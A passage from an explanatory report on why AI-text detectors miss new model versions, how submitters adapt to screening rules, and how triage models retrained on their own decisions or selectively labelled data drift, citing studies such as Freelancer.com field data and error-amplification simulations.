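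The third row shows the usual situation just after a release, when people are already using a model but nobody has trained a detector on it. Detection still worked well for most new versions. But among Meta's models, it fell from 99.2% for Llama 4 Maverick to 3.8% for the next version in the study, Muse-Glimmer. A simple word-frequency detector also failed, catching only 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Allowing 5% false alarms instead of 1% raised the main detector's detection rate for Muse-Glimmer to only 14%.

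Detectors trained on newer models also often failed on older ones. Those trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. In 41 of 104 pairings of a newer and an older model from the same vendor, the detector trained on the newer model missed more than half of the older model's rewrites. An archive of several years' submissions contains text from many versions, so a detector trained only on the newest ones could miss much of the machine-written text.

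Vocabulary seems to explain much of this. For each pair of versions, Nakajima and Mizuno compared the word frequencies P and Q using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much word frequencies differ between two model versions. It is 0 when both versions use every word equally often and 1 when they share no words. The larger the JSD was, the less well detection carried over from one version to the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions that detectors trained only on earlier versions mostly missed, were also the furthest in vocabulary from their vendors' earlier versions. This does not prove that vocabulary causes the failures, but an operator could compute the JSD from a small sample of a new model's output to get an early warning that detection may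 fail.

The experiment covered only one journal and complete rewrites, and it left out models from Anthropic and Google. Lighter editing is harder to detect. In a smaller trial, Nakajima and Mizuno asked the models only to improve an abstract's clarity and coherence. Even detectors trained on the right version had a median detection rate of 76%, compared with 97% for complete rewrites at the same scale.

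### Combining detectors

An institution with rewrites from all 23 versions could run 23 separate detectors and flag an abstract if any of them does. This caught at least 98.6% of every version's rewrites, but it wrongly flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. Each detector had a false alarm rate of 1%, and the errors only partly overlapped. (If they had been unrelated, the total would have been 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%.)

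Alternatively, the institution could train one detector on a pool of rewrites from every version. The pooled detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of human abstracts and missed a median of 2.8% of rewrites, but it missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's, even with some of them in its training data. Training on all the available rewrites instead of a sample did not fix this. Setting a single threshold for the 23 detectors as a group was a reasonable compromise, which wrongly flagged 1.1% of human abstracts and missed 16% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

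Nakajima and Mizuno also tested version 3.3.2 of the commercial detector Pangram. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. It missed 6.5% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 80% of those by Muse-Glimmer, but the miss rate showed no significant trend by model release date. The rate also varied by field, from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences, so a training pool cleaned with Pangram would keep more machine text in some fields than in others.

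### What the misses do to a training pool

Suppose an institution wants to train its next triage model only on human-written submissions. It has 1,000 submissions, 500 of them rewritten by a new model, and a detector that catches 3.8% of the machine-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. The detector removes 19 machine-written texts and 5 human ones. The other 481 machine-written texts enter the training pool labeled as human, alongside 495 human ones. The pool is still 49% machine-written, down from 50%, and about a fifth of the removed texts were human.

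The same calculation with the other Muse-Glimmer results gives:

| Detector | Machine texts flagged, of 500 | Human texts flagged, of 500 | Machine share of the "human" pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on earlier versions only | 19 | 5 | 49% |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 101 | 0 | 44% |
| Pooled detector | 331 | 4 | 25% |
| Trained on Muse-Glimmer | 487 | 5 | 3% |
| 23 detectors, any one flags | 493 | 60 | 2% |

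This is close to a worst case, because every machine text comes from the version that is hardest to detect. If only 100 of the 500 came from that version and the detector caught 99% of the rest, the pool would be about 17% machine-written. That could still do harm, since a detector later trained on this pool would learn to classify the new model's style as human.

### Does regular retraining solve the problem?

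*DACTYL* (2025) argues that it largely does. The paper compares AI detection to the long contest over social media bots, and recommends that developers keep monitoring a detector and retraining it on texts it has trouble classifying. The 99.9% median supports this view because it shows that detectors can learn to recognise a new version once they have examples. Newer models are also not necessarily harder to detect. In *LLMTrace* (2025), one detector did better on newer models, most plausibly because its training data covered them better. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) classes the arrival of new language models as covariate shift, the kind that new examples can fix.

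The improvement can be partial, however. Two models came out while Huang and colleagues were finishing their study, so they tested their detectors before and after adding 1,150 passages from those models to the training data. They set a strict threshold of one false alarm per 20,000 human passages. The detection rate of the detector that reads images of pages rose from 20% to 75% on mathematical proofs by GPT-6 Astra, and from 43% to 59% on those by Claude Opus 5.5. A version that reads the papers' source code stayed at about 42% on Claude's prose. More examples might have helped, but the researchers had a limited budget.

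Retraining also comes late. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) tested Pangram when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, and found that the detector flagged only 34% of the model's abstracts. Pangram's own tests found 99.5% detection at the time, perhaps because they used different prompts or longer texts. Pangram did much better in the paper's tests after an update in May, but by then OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 followed in June. Most releases don't cause a collapse in detection, but nobody can be sure which ones will without testing them.

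The delay in updating detectors for new language models matters less for a training pool than for live screening. A conference that rejects papers on arrival has to use whatever detector exists that day. An operator who retrains a triage model once a year can store the submissions and scan them again with an updated detector, provided it still recognises text from older models. Only the most recent submissions would then depend on a detector that had not caught up with the newest models.

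A shortage of human text may be the harder problem. Developers can cheaply generate examples of a new language model's writing, but human writing changes too, and they can't be sure that text from after 2022 is human. Ren and colleagues simulated the effect of relying on old text by training detectors on abstracts from 2010 and testing them on later ones, all from before ChatGPT. Their detector recognised 86% of human sentences from 2010 as human, but only 73% of those from 2020. A word-frequency method of the kind used for the consumer complaint estimates classed 15% of sentences from 2020 as AI-written. If developers keep retraining on old human text, false accusations will eventually increase. Ren and colleagues know of no solution except paying people to write.

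One way to shorten the delay for new language models is to train a detector on known human texts together with the unlabelled texts it has to judge. The method looks for a rule that accepts the known human texts but as few of the others as possible. Texts from the same language model resemble each other, so with a large enough batch the method can pick them out without labels. On text from unfamiliar language models, it did about as well as a detector trained on labelled examples. The method would suit a triage operator, who already has all the submissions, but it still needs human text that resembles what people write today.

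### AI use and quality are different labels

Even a perfect AI-text detector would not identify which submissions are good. Huang and colleagues had a language model judge the correctness of 1,100 pairs of proofs, each with one proof written by a human and one by AI. Their detectors responded to style, flagging most of the correct AI proofs, at rates only a few points below those for incorrect AI proofs, and none of the incorrect human proofs.

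The relationship between AI use and quality may vary between intakes. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) examined 69,209 health informatics articles and concluded that AI-assisted writing is not simply a marker of lower-quality work. This doesn't necessarily conflict with what Kusumegi and colleagues found, because journals had already filtered the health articles, while the archives also held papers that never reached a journal.

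Deleting the flagged texts is therefore a poor way to prepare a triage model's training data. The model would learn only from human writing and then have to score an intake that may be half machine-written, as happened with e-rater and the AI essays. Keeping those texts, with the detector's result as an extra input and independent quality labels for both groups, would let the model learn how polished prose relates to quality in each group. But after a release like Muse-Glimmer, the detector will misclassify most of the new model's texts until someone updates it, and the triage model will score them as if they were human-written.

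## How submitters adapt, and what that does to the signals

Polished prose can stop being a sign of quality simply because machines write more of it, which may have happened with the manuscripts that Kusumegi and colleagues studied. It can also stop because applicants polish their writing knowing that it improves their chances. Strategic classification, a standard model of such adaptation in computer science, predicts who will adapt and by how much.

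### The best response to a pass mark

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from a finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used the number of books to select pupils, parents could fill the attic with unread books, and the school would soon learn little about a child from the number.

The model is a game with two moves. The institution publishes a decision rule f. A submitter with features x sees the rule and picks the new features z that maximise

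f(z) − c(x, z)

Here f(z) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and c(x, z) is the cost of changing x into z, in units where passing is worth 1. (Hardt and colleagues use 1 and −1, which only changes the scale.) Submitters who already pass do nothing. Those who would fail look for the change with the lowest c(x, z) that would let them pass, and make it if c(x, z) is less than 1.

The institution knows all this when it picks its rule, and it wants its decisions to be correct for each submitter's original features. Both sides can gain here, unlike a spammer and a spam filter, because a good college wants to admit a strong student.

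In an invented example, 100 people apply for a grant, and a triage model scores how closely each application fits the call. Before any tailoring, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the 40 applicants above 60 are the strong ones. Applicants can raise their scores by tailoring their applications, but they find it worth adding at most 20 points, and only if that gets them over the pass mark. With a mark of 60, everyone who starts above 40 passes, including 20 weak applicants. An agency that foresees this sets the mark at 80, which only the strong applicants will reach by tailoring.

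AI then cuts the cost to 0.01 a point, so applicants will add up to 100 points.

| Points an applicant will add | Pass mark | Strong applicants who pass, of 40 | Weak applicants who pass, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Up to 20 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Up to 20 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Up to 100, with AI | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Up to 100, with AI | 160 | 40 | 0 |
| Up to 100 for half of them, 20 for the rest | 80 | 40 | 30 |
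| Up to 100 for half of them, 20 for the rest | 160 | 20 | 0 |

If tailoring becomes equally easier for everyone, the agency can restore the old result by raising the mark to 160. But strong applicants then put more effort into tailoring. On a scale where passing is worth 1, their average effort rises from 0.25 with a mark of 80 to 0.80 with a mark of 160. Many real scores also have a ceiling, such as full marks on a rubric, so the agency may not be able to set the mark high enough.

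The situation is worse if only half of the applicants have the AI tool, because no pass mark selects just the 40 strong applicants. A mark of 80 lets in 30 weak applicants who have the tool, and a mark of 160 shuts out 20 strong applicants who don't.

Even finding a good rule can be hard when there are many features instead of one score. Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient method gets close to the best possible rule when the cost of changing features is the price of the new ones minus the value of the old ones, as with books. For costs in general, they prove that finding even a nearly best rule is NP-hard, which means a fast method probably doesn't exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can always find even a rule that small changes wouldn't improve.

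Still, a rule that allows for adaptation can help even if its designer misjudges how much submitters lose by adapting. Hardt and colleagues tried their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They guessed how much a spammer would lose by making each change. Removing a link to malware, for example, would be a large loss because the link was the point of the message. Their rule did better than a standard classifier even when the guesses were far off and spammers did only a little gaming.

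### Improvement, clarity and polish

Hardt and colleagues compare each decision with the submitter's original features, so their model treats every change as gaming. Applicants also change in ways that an institution should welcome. A simple way to separate these is to write the score as a sum:

score = merit + error in expression + polish

A programmer who learns a programming language the job requires becomes a better candidate and deserves a higher score. A capable programmer who writes poor English may score lower than she deserves, and help with her cover letter corrects that error. Other polishing raises the score without justification, for example when a letter seems tailored to a job advertisement the applicant never read.

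Suppose that merit and errors in expression are unrelated and each have a variance of 1 across applicants. Merit then accounts for half of the variation in scores. If a writing tool cuts the variance of the errors to 0.25, merit accounts for 80%. If applicants instead add polish that is unrelated to merit and has a variance of 1, merit's share drops to a third. Polish that adds the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

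One AI tool can do all of this at once, and the institution sees only the combined effect, so finding out whether AI makes applications more or less informative requires data.

### What happened on Freelancer.com

The best field data come from Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. Human employers choose among them, so the data show what happened to a signal but not how a triage model would respond.

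Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. To measure tailoring, they had a language model answer nine questions about a proposal, each worth up to two points. Five questions concern the particular job, such as whether the worker has read the advertisement and understands how complex the task is, and four concern general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific questions count double, but they earn nothing if the proposal is nearly identical to another by the same worker. The researchers rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's answers matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' answers matched each other.

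Galdin and Silbert then estimated how much employers would pay for tailoring. Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved the worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. (Bids ran from $30 to $250.) For jobs posted after late March 2024, the equivalent cut was $14.85. Scores had also become more spread out by then, so the value of a single point fell by almost two thirds.

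Tailoring seems to have mattered because it took effort. Before ChatGPT, the same worker wrote more tailored proposals when she spent longer between opening the advertisement and applying, though the average time was about a minute and a half. Workers who spent longer were also more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Proposals from the platform's own AI tool had an average tailoring score of 11.9, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and the AI proposals that took longer tended to score lower. In the later period, time spent predicted five-star work as well as before, but the tailoring score no longer did, so employers could no longer judge effort from the text.

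Cui and colleagues studied the platform's AI tool more closely, using about five million letters from 2023. Freelancer.com launched the tool on 19 April that year, only for workers on its more expensive membership plans, so the researchers could compare how letters changed among workers who got the tool and workers who didn't. They had to assume that the effect of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, had settled by then. They measured tailoring by how much a letter and the job advertisement overlapped in distinctive words, meaning words that are rare in other texts.

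Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it for a letter raised that letter's tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had tailored their letters least gained the most. Access had about half the usual effect for a worker whose earlier tailoring was one standard deviation above average. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 5%, but this result did not hold up in a robustness check.

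The tool had a larger effect on the market as a whole. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so workers who still tailored their own letters lost part of the credit for it. The link to callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Genuine emails containing "agenda" suffered in the same way in the spam example.

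Employers adjusted within the first month. Those who had hired on the platform before cut the weight they gave tailoring by about half, and the others by a little over a quarter. A triage model with fixed parameters would have kept giving tailoring the same weight until its operator retrained it.

Employers turned to work histories instead. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, grew 22% stronger. The link between reputation and final offers did not change significantly. Overall hiring rates, job completion rates and wages stayed the same. Relying more on work histories probably favours established workers over newcomers, who have no reviews.

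Even before the tool, tailoring was a weak signal, explaining less than 0.03% of the variation in callbacks beyond what other information explained. The average job attracted about 50 bids, so chance and unmeasured details decided most individual outcomes.

### Who gets hired, according to a fitted model

These measurements don't show whether employers ended up with worse workers, because nobody observes ability directly. Galdin and Silbert estimated it by fitting an economic model to the data from before ChatGPT. The model assumes that able workers find it easier to write a good proposal, so they put in more effort and employers can infer ability from the result. The researchers inferred each worker's ability and costs from the worker's bid and effort, then simulated the same market with proposals that carry no information.

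In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fall 5%. Employers end up less than 1% better off, because the lower wages make up for the less able workers.

The fitted model produces this result for two reasons. Able workers tend to have slightly higher costs, so they struggle when employers choose mainly on price. And the visible facts about a worker, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. If this is right, employers who turn to work histories are replacing a weakened signal with a poor one. But the model can measure only the kind of ability that proposals used to reveal, and reputation may be a better guide to other qualities, such as reliability.

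The simulation is an extreme case in which tailoring loses all its value. The measured value fell by 42%, so the real change in who got hired by 2024 was probably smaller. The simulation is also consistent with the steady overall hiring rate that Cui and colleagues found, because its share of jobs filled falls by only 1.5%. Most of the simulated change is in who fills the jobs.

### Uneven skill at polishing

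In the grant example, no pass mark worked when only half the applicants had an AI tool. Qian and Yu (2026) prove a much more general result of this kind in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*.

In one model, an employer must fill a fixed share of positions. The employer sees each applicant's CV but not x, the merit that the CV doesn't show. Applicants also submit a report, r, such as a cover letter or a take-home task. They can inflate it beyond their merit at a cost of c((r − x)/θ), where θ is their skill at inflating reports. If the job is worth 1 and c(u) = u², then θ is the largest number of points an applicant is willing to add. The employer can use any selection rule, including a lottery in which better reports earn better odds.

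The proof starts by comparing two applicants with equally good CVs. One has more merit (x₁ > x₂), but the other has more skill at inflating (θ₂ > θ₁). Under any rule, their chances of getting the job, q₁ and q₂, satisfy

q₁ − q₂ ≤ c( (x₁ − x₂) / (θ₂ − θ₁) )

This holds because the weaker applicant can always send the same report as the stronger one, and would do so if it earned much better odds and she could produce it easily. Suppose their merit differs by 10 points and c(u) = u². The stronger applicant's chance can then be at most 25 percentage points higher if their skill differs by 20 points, and at most 1 percentage point higher if their skill differs by 100 points.

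The next step assumes that, among applicants with equally good CVs, skill at inflating reports is unrelated to merit, so strong and weak applicants have the same range of skill. When that range is very wide, two random applicants usually differ far more in skill than in merit. Averaged over all levels of skill, strong applicants' chances are then at most slightly better than weak applicants'. As the range grows, this advantage shrinks to nothing, and the employer might as well hire on CVs alone. Qian and Yu call this "strategic feature collapse".

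A general rise in skill doesn't have this effect. If everyone's skill lies between k and k + 1, the employer can demand more as k grows, as the agency did when it raised its mark to 160. Demanding more doesn't help when skill is spread between 1 and k + 1. Unequal access to good AI tools, or unequal skill in using them, therefore threatens the signal more than cheap AI for everyone does.

An employer may keep asking for reports that no longer affect who gets hired, because the burden falls on applicants. Qian and Yu model an economy in which this waste uses up almost all of the jobs' value to the people hired, even though employers could have chosen the same people from CVs alone.

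These results are proved mathematically, without any data. They describe what happens as differences in skill grow without limit, and for some distributions of skill, the value of reports can fade very slowly. An employer can't use the theorem to work out how much a cover letter is worth today.

### The two-track rule

To capture the value that remains, Qian and Yu propose that the employer admit applicants with very good CVs without asking for a report. Some applicants whose CVs would normally rule them out can also get in, but only with a report that clears a bar set just beyond what the most skilled inflater could reach without real merit.

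Suppose these applicants' merit runs from 0 to 10 and nobody is willing to add more than 100 points. The employer sets the bar at 107.5. An applicant with a merit of 5 would have to add 102.5 points, so she doesn't try. One with a merit of 9 needs 98.5 points and will try only if her skill is at least that high. Everyone who gets in this way has a merit of at least 7.5, but most strong applicants fail because they aren't skilled enough at inflating reports. Similarly, the pass mark of 160 in the grant example admitted only strong applicants with the AI tool. To make room for these extra hires, the employer slightly raises the CV standard for direct admission.

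Qian and Yu prove that, when skill varies widely, this simple rule achieves nearly all the gain that any rule could get from reports. For some cost functions, the rule also needs lower bars, where clearing one gives only a chance of admission. The gain is proportional to 1/s, where s measures how widely skill varies. In one of their examples, hiring on CVs alone gives a total value of 1.375, and reports add about 5/(512s), which is less than 0.1% of that value when s is 10.

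There are practical drawbacks too. People hired through the report track use up almost all of the job's value in producing their reports. The employer also has to know the upper limit of skill, which would probably change whenever a better language model came out. If skill has no upper limit, there is no longer a gain of this size.

### When AI makes the signal clearer

Much depends on the assumption that skill at inflating reports is unrelated to merit. Qian and Yu defend it with the example of surgeons, whose ability to polish a CV with AI need not reflect how well they operate. They also acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker applicants most, but the studies they cite did not test the assumption directly.

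In the earlier calculation, merit and errors each have a variance of 1, so merit accounts for half of the variation in scores. If AI adds polish equal to half of each applicant's merit, strong applicants gain most, and merit's share rises to 69%. If the polish instead favors weak applicants by the same amount, merit's share falls to 20%.

Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) reach the same conclusion with their own model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*. In their model, AI can either increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes, depending on how it changes experts' signals compared with those of non-experts.

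Cowgill and colleagues also ran experiments in hiring and startup investing. When senders had access to ChatGPT, evaluators' accuracy fell by 4% to 9%. But evaluators judged senders from non-English-speaking countries more accurately, probably because AI mostly fixed awkward English that had been hiding their merit.

Stronger evidence for the benefits of writing help comes from a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labour market. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) gave some of them software that improves the writing in a CV but doesn't generate text. Employers hired these jobseekers 8% more often and paid them 10% more.

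Employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired, which would be surprising if the software had helped weak candidates pass as strong ones. This is better evidence of a clearer signal than the increase in hiring, since polished writing with little behind it can win jobs too. Wiles and colleagues explain the result with a model in which good writing makes ability easier to judge but is not itself a sign of ability.

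Their result is compatible with the losses on Freelancer.com because the CV software corrected text that jobseekers had written about themselves, while Freelancer.com's tool wrote the whole letter, including the tailoring to the job that had previously taken effort. Employers there valued that tailoring most and had never paid a detectable premium for general writing quality, so the tool undermined the letter's main value to them.

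AI can also improve the parts of a cover letter that matter less to recruiters. Four economists at Tilburg University compared letters that jobseekers wrote with and without AI. According to IO+'s *AI improves cover letters, not hiring chances* (2026), AI improved the standard elements but hardly changed the motivation, which is often what recruiters care about most, and it barely raised the chance of an interview.

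### Learning a rule that nobody publishes

In the basic model, submitters know the rule. Real institutions often keep it secret to prevent gaming, but Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions.

A submitter with unlimited attempts and a single score to beat can easily find the hidden pass mark. If the mark lies between 0 and 100, the submitter can try 50, then 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keep halving the range to get within one point in seven attempts. Real applicants get far less information. Before ChatGPT, workers in the Freelancer.com data who applied more than once sent an average of 28 applications, mostly for different jobs and mostly without success. But applicants can pool what they learn, such as through consultants who see many clients' results.

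An institution can also reveal part of its rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), submitters assign a probability to each rule the institution might be using. The institution can announce a set of rules that includes the real one, and submitters respond based on how likely they think each rule in the set is. Finding the best set to announce can be NP-hard, so there is no known fast method for deciding how much to reveal in every case.

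Language models may make secrecy even less useful, because people can already get a good general idea from them of what lenders and employers look for. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) tested this in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, using five settings based on real data: hiring, loans, law school, personal income and public assistance. In each, 1,000 simulated people decided how much effort to put into changing each of their features.

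For comparison, the researchers calculated a theoretical best response. These simulated people know roughly how the score responds to each feature, and choose the efforts e₁, e₂ and so on that maximise

estimated score − ½ (e₁² + e₂² + …)

In the hiring setting, a unit of effort changes an applicant's education or computer skills by one unit, but changes previous salary or self-reported years of coding by two. Only education and computer skills affect whether the applicant is qualified. If the score weighted all four features equally, the applicant's best response would be to put twice as much effort into each feature that doesn't affect qualification as into each one that does.

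The researchers then asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to advise the same people without showing them the rule. In most settings, the advice raised average scores and real qualifications about as much as the theoretical best response did. GPT-5 did better than the theoretical response in two settings, which is possible because that response also takes effort into account and only approximates the score. The models' advice spread effort more evenly over the features and varied more from person to person. On average, it was closest to the theoretical response when there were few features to change.

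This suggests that the theory is a reasonable guide to how applicants with AI advice will behave as a group, but a poor guide to how individuals will. It also suggests that an institution gains little by hiding a conventional rule, since the models did well without seeing it. The evidence comes only from simulated people who followed the advice exactly, and it covers numbers such as income and education, not prose. With prose, applicants might not need advice, because a language model that scores applications may favour text it wrote itself.

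Anything applicants learn about a rule can become outdated when the institution retrains its triage model. But the new model is trained on applications that people had already adapted to the old one, so some of what they learnt may still work.

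## Labels that come from the model's own decisions

Retraining a triage model requires labels as well as text. Spam filters get labels from recipients. Funding agencies and employers rarely have labels that good, so they often have to retrain on decisions that the triage model influenced or made.

A grant proposal could get its label from four sources, listed here from the most to the least independent of the model's score.

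| Source of the label | How the score can affect it |
|---|---|
| A later outcome, such as whether the project produced results | The outcome exists only for funded proposals |
| An expert who has not seen the score | Not at all, if the agency also ignores the score when choosing what the expert reads |
| Staff who have seen the score | As far as staff follow it |
| The model's own decision | Completely |

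Outcomes come first as labels because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the text, but a score can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a benefits office flags a worrying message, a case manager helps the claimant, and no harm follows. A model retrained on that outcome would learn that such messages are safe. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) shows that updating a score that already drives interventions can make its probabilities wrong in this way. A score can also make the outcome it predicts more likely. In Fybish and Susnjak's example, a bank charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

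### Outcomes that nobody sees

The larger problem is that most outcomes are missing. A rejected applicant never does the job, so the employer can't find out whether the rejection was a mistake. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017, but medical researchers had known about a closely related problem since at least 1983. Hospitals confirm a disease only in patients doctors choose to test, which distorts estimates of how accurate a diagnosis is.

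*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as

Y = Z × Y*

In the formula Y = Y* × Z, Y is the outcome the institution records, Y* is the outcome an applicant would have if accepted (1 for success, 0 for failure), and Z is 1 for an accepted applicant and 0 for a rejected one. Y is therefore 0 both for someone who failed in the job and for someone who never got it. An employer that leaves rejected applicants out of its training data has selective labels. If it keeps them in as failures, and its triage model rejected them, it is training on model-made labels.

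Unlike wrong acceptances, which eventually come to light, wrong rejections stay hidden. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), which discusses how companies choose among new ideas, calls the failures of screening "by construction, invisible".

Leaving rejected applicants out of the training data can also make a model wrong about the kinds of applicants the data includes. Suppose 100 self-taught programmers apply for jobs, and the employer hires the 10 who impressed its staff in conversation. Eight of them do well. If the employer had hired all 100, 30 would have done well. Nobody recorded the conversations, so a model trained on the hires predicts an 80% chance of success for every self-taught programmer who applies next year. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that such a model estimates the chance of success only for people whom a human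 already expected to succeed.

Two partial remedies use the behaviour of human decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that some are stricter than others. If applications are assigned to readers at random, the outcomes of the extra people a lenient reader accepts show how borderline cases turn out. The 2018 paper on expert consistency instead fills in missing outcomes with the experts' judgement, but only for cases that they consistently place in one class. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a version of this idea in simulations of a child-maltreatment hotline, where staff learn the outcome only of the calls they investigate. Combining observed outcomes with expert judgements worked best in every simulation except the one designed to make the method fail. Agreement among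 experts is poor evidence when they share a bias, because they can all make the same mistake.

An institution could collect some of the missing labels more directly by accepting or fully reviewing a random sample of the cases its model would reject, although this requires money and staff time.

### How far staff follow a score

When outcomes are missing, staff decisions are the obvious substitute. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review. The more those reviewers rely on the tool's score, the less independent their labels are.

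The best field evidence suggests that experts may rely very little on a model's score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. The researchers trained two models on the university's past admission decisions and converted each model's output to a score from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each applicant, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

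Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, from about 4.0% to 4.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The result doesn't rule out a modest effect, since the margin of error extends to a rise of about 1.1 points, more than a quarter of the starting rate. The experiment compared one score with another, so it can't show how decisions would have differed if officers had seen no score.

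A laboratory experiment found much greater deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose among job candidates with or without simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI was severely biased, they picked the candidates it favored about 90% of the time, according to HCAMag. Wilson and colleagues add that some people could be swayed even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

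The candidates in that experiment were equally qualified, so participants had little else to base their decisions on. The admissions officers had essays, recommendation letters and years of practice, and nobody used the score as a cut-off. Real triage probably falls between these cases. A reviewer with two minutes for each of 400 similar cover letters may be closer to Wilson's participants than to the admissions officers.

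Other evidence is mixed too. Lee and colleagues cite a study of felony sentencing in Virginia in which risk scores influenced judges, but judges used them less over time. Child-welfare hotline workers followed scores less often when the displayed score was wrong. But in another experiment, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

Labels that don't depend on the model's score can also be inaccurate. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who made more exceptions to a job test's recommendations tended to hire worse workers.

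### When errors become labels

If staff follow a wrong score, the mistake enters the database as a correct label. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examines retraining on such labels. Its main example is a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die within 48 hours. If the model wrongly predicts death, doctors may move the patient to palliative care. If the patient then dies, the record shows a correct prediction.

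The simulations used real hospital records, with the model updated each year up to 2019. A false alarm became the recorded label with probability p. In most tests p was 1, which corresponds to full automation. The mathematics is the same if wrong rejections become labels instead, as they would in triage.

The model got worse at predicting the true labels over the years, and it declined faster when its initial error rate was higher. But such a model can appear stable or even improving when it is tested against the recorded labels. The extreme case is a triage model whose own decisions are its labels. If it rejects 60 of 300 good proposals, the database lists those 60 as bad, so a test against the database finds no errors.

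Human corrections helped more than a stricter threshold. Adam and colleagues compared two models. One raised false alarms on 20% of negative cases, and people corrected a random half of those false alarms. The other raised false alarms on 10% of negative cases and received no corrections. Both produced about the same number of wrong labels at first, but the model with human corrections deteriorated less. Adjusting the threshold removes only the low-confidence errors near it, while the random corrections also removed some high-confidence errors.

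More frequent updates made the decline worse when operators kept only a sliding window of recent data, but did no detectable extra harm when they kept all the old data. Suppose an archive starts with 10,000 correctly labelled cases and gains 1,000 each year, of which 10% have wrong labels. After five years, 3.3% of the labels in the full archive are wrong, compared with 10% in the latest 5,000 cases.

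Old labels are the least contaminated by the model, but they date from before AI-written submissions, when polished prose meant something different. An operator who discards them to keep up with the new style is left with a training set that contains a larger share of the model's own mistakes.

Finding and removing the wrong labels automatically is hard. Adam and colleagues tried three detection methods, and on credit-risk data none did better than chance. The errors are systematic, so the model can't distinguish them from ordinary examples. On the hospital data, the most effective fix was to drop every case the model had predicted as positive. The equivalent in triage would be to drop every case the model rejected, which would remove the false labels but bring back selective labels, since only accepted cases would remain.

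Adam and colleagues also suggest recording a clinician's opinion before the prediction appears, for a random fraction of patients. Asking afterwards is unreliable, because the prediction may already have influenced the answer. An employer could do the same by having staff grade some applications before seeing the score.

### A model of the whole loop

In the hospital simulations, patients didn't change their records to please the model. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, add applicants who do, which makes theirs the closest formal model of the loop in this setting. Using college admissions as an example, they assume that each round t goes as follows:

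1. N new applicants learn last round's model, f_{t−1}, and change their features if passing is worth the cost. This is the best response from strategic classification.
2. The college takes last round's N applications and labels each one with the decision of f_{t−1}.
3. People label K further cases, drawn from the population as it was before anyone adapted.
4. The college adds both groups to its old training set, fits a new model f_t, and uses it on the new applicants.

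The training set S therefore grows by N + K cases a round:

S_t = S_{t−1} ∪ {N model-labelled cases} ∪ {K human-labelled cases}

Human labels are expensive, so Xie and Zhang take K to be much smaller than N.

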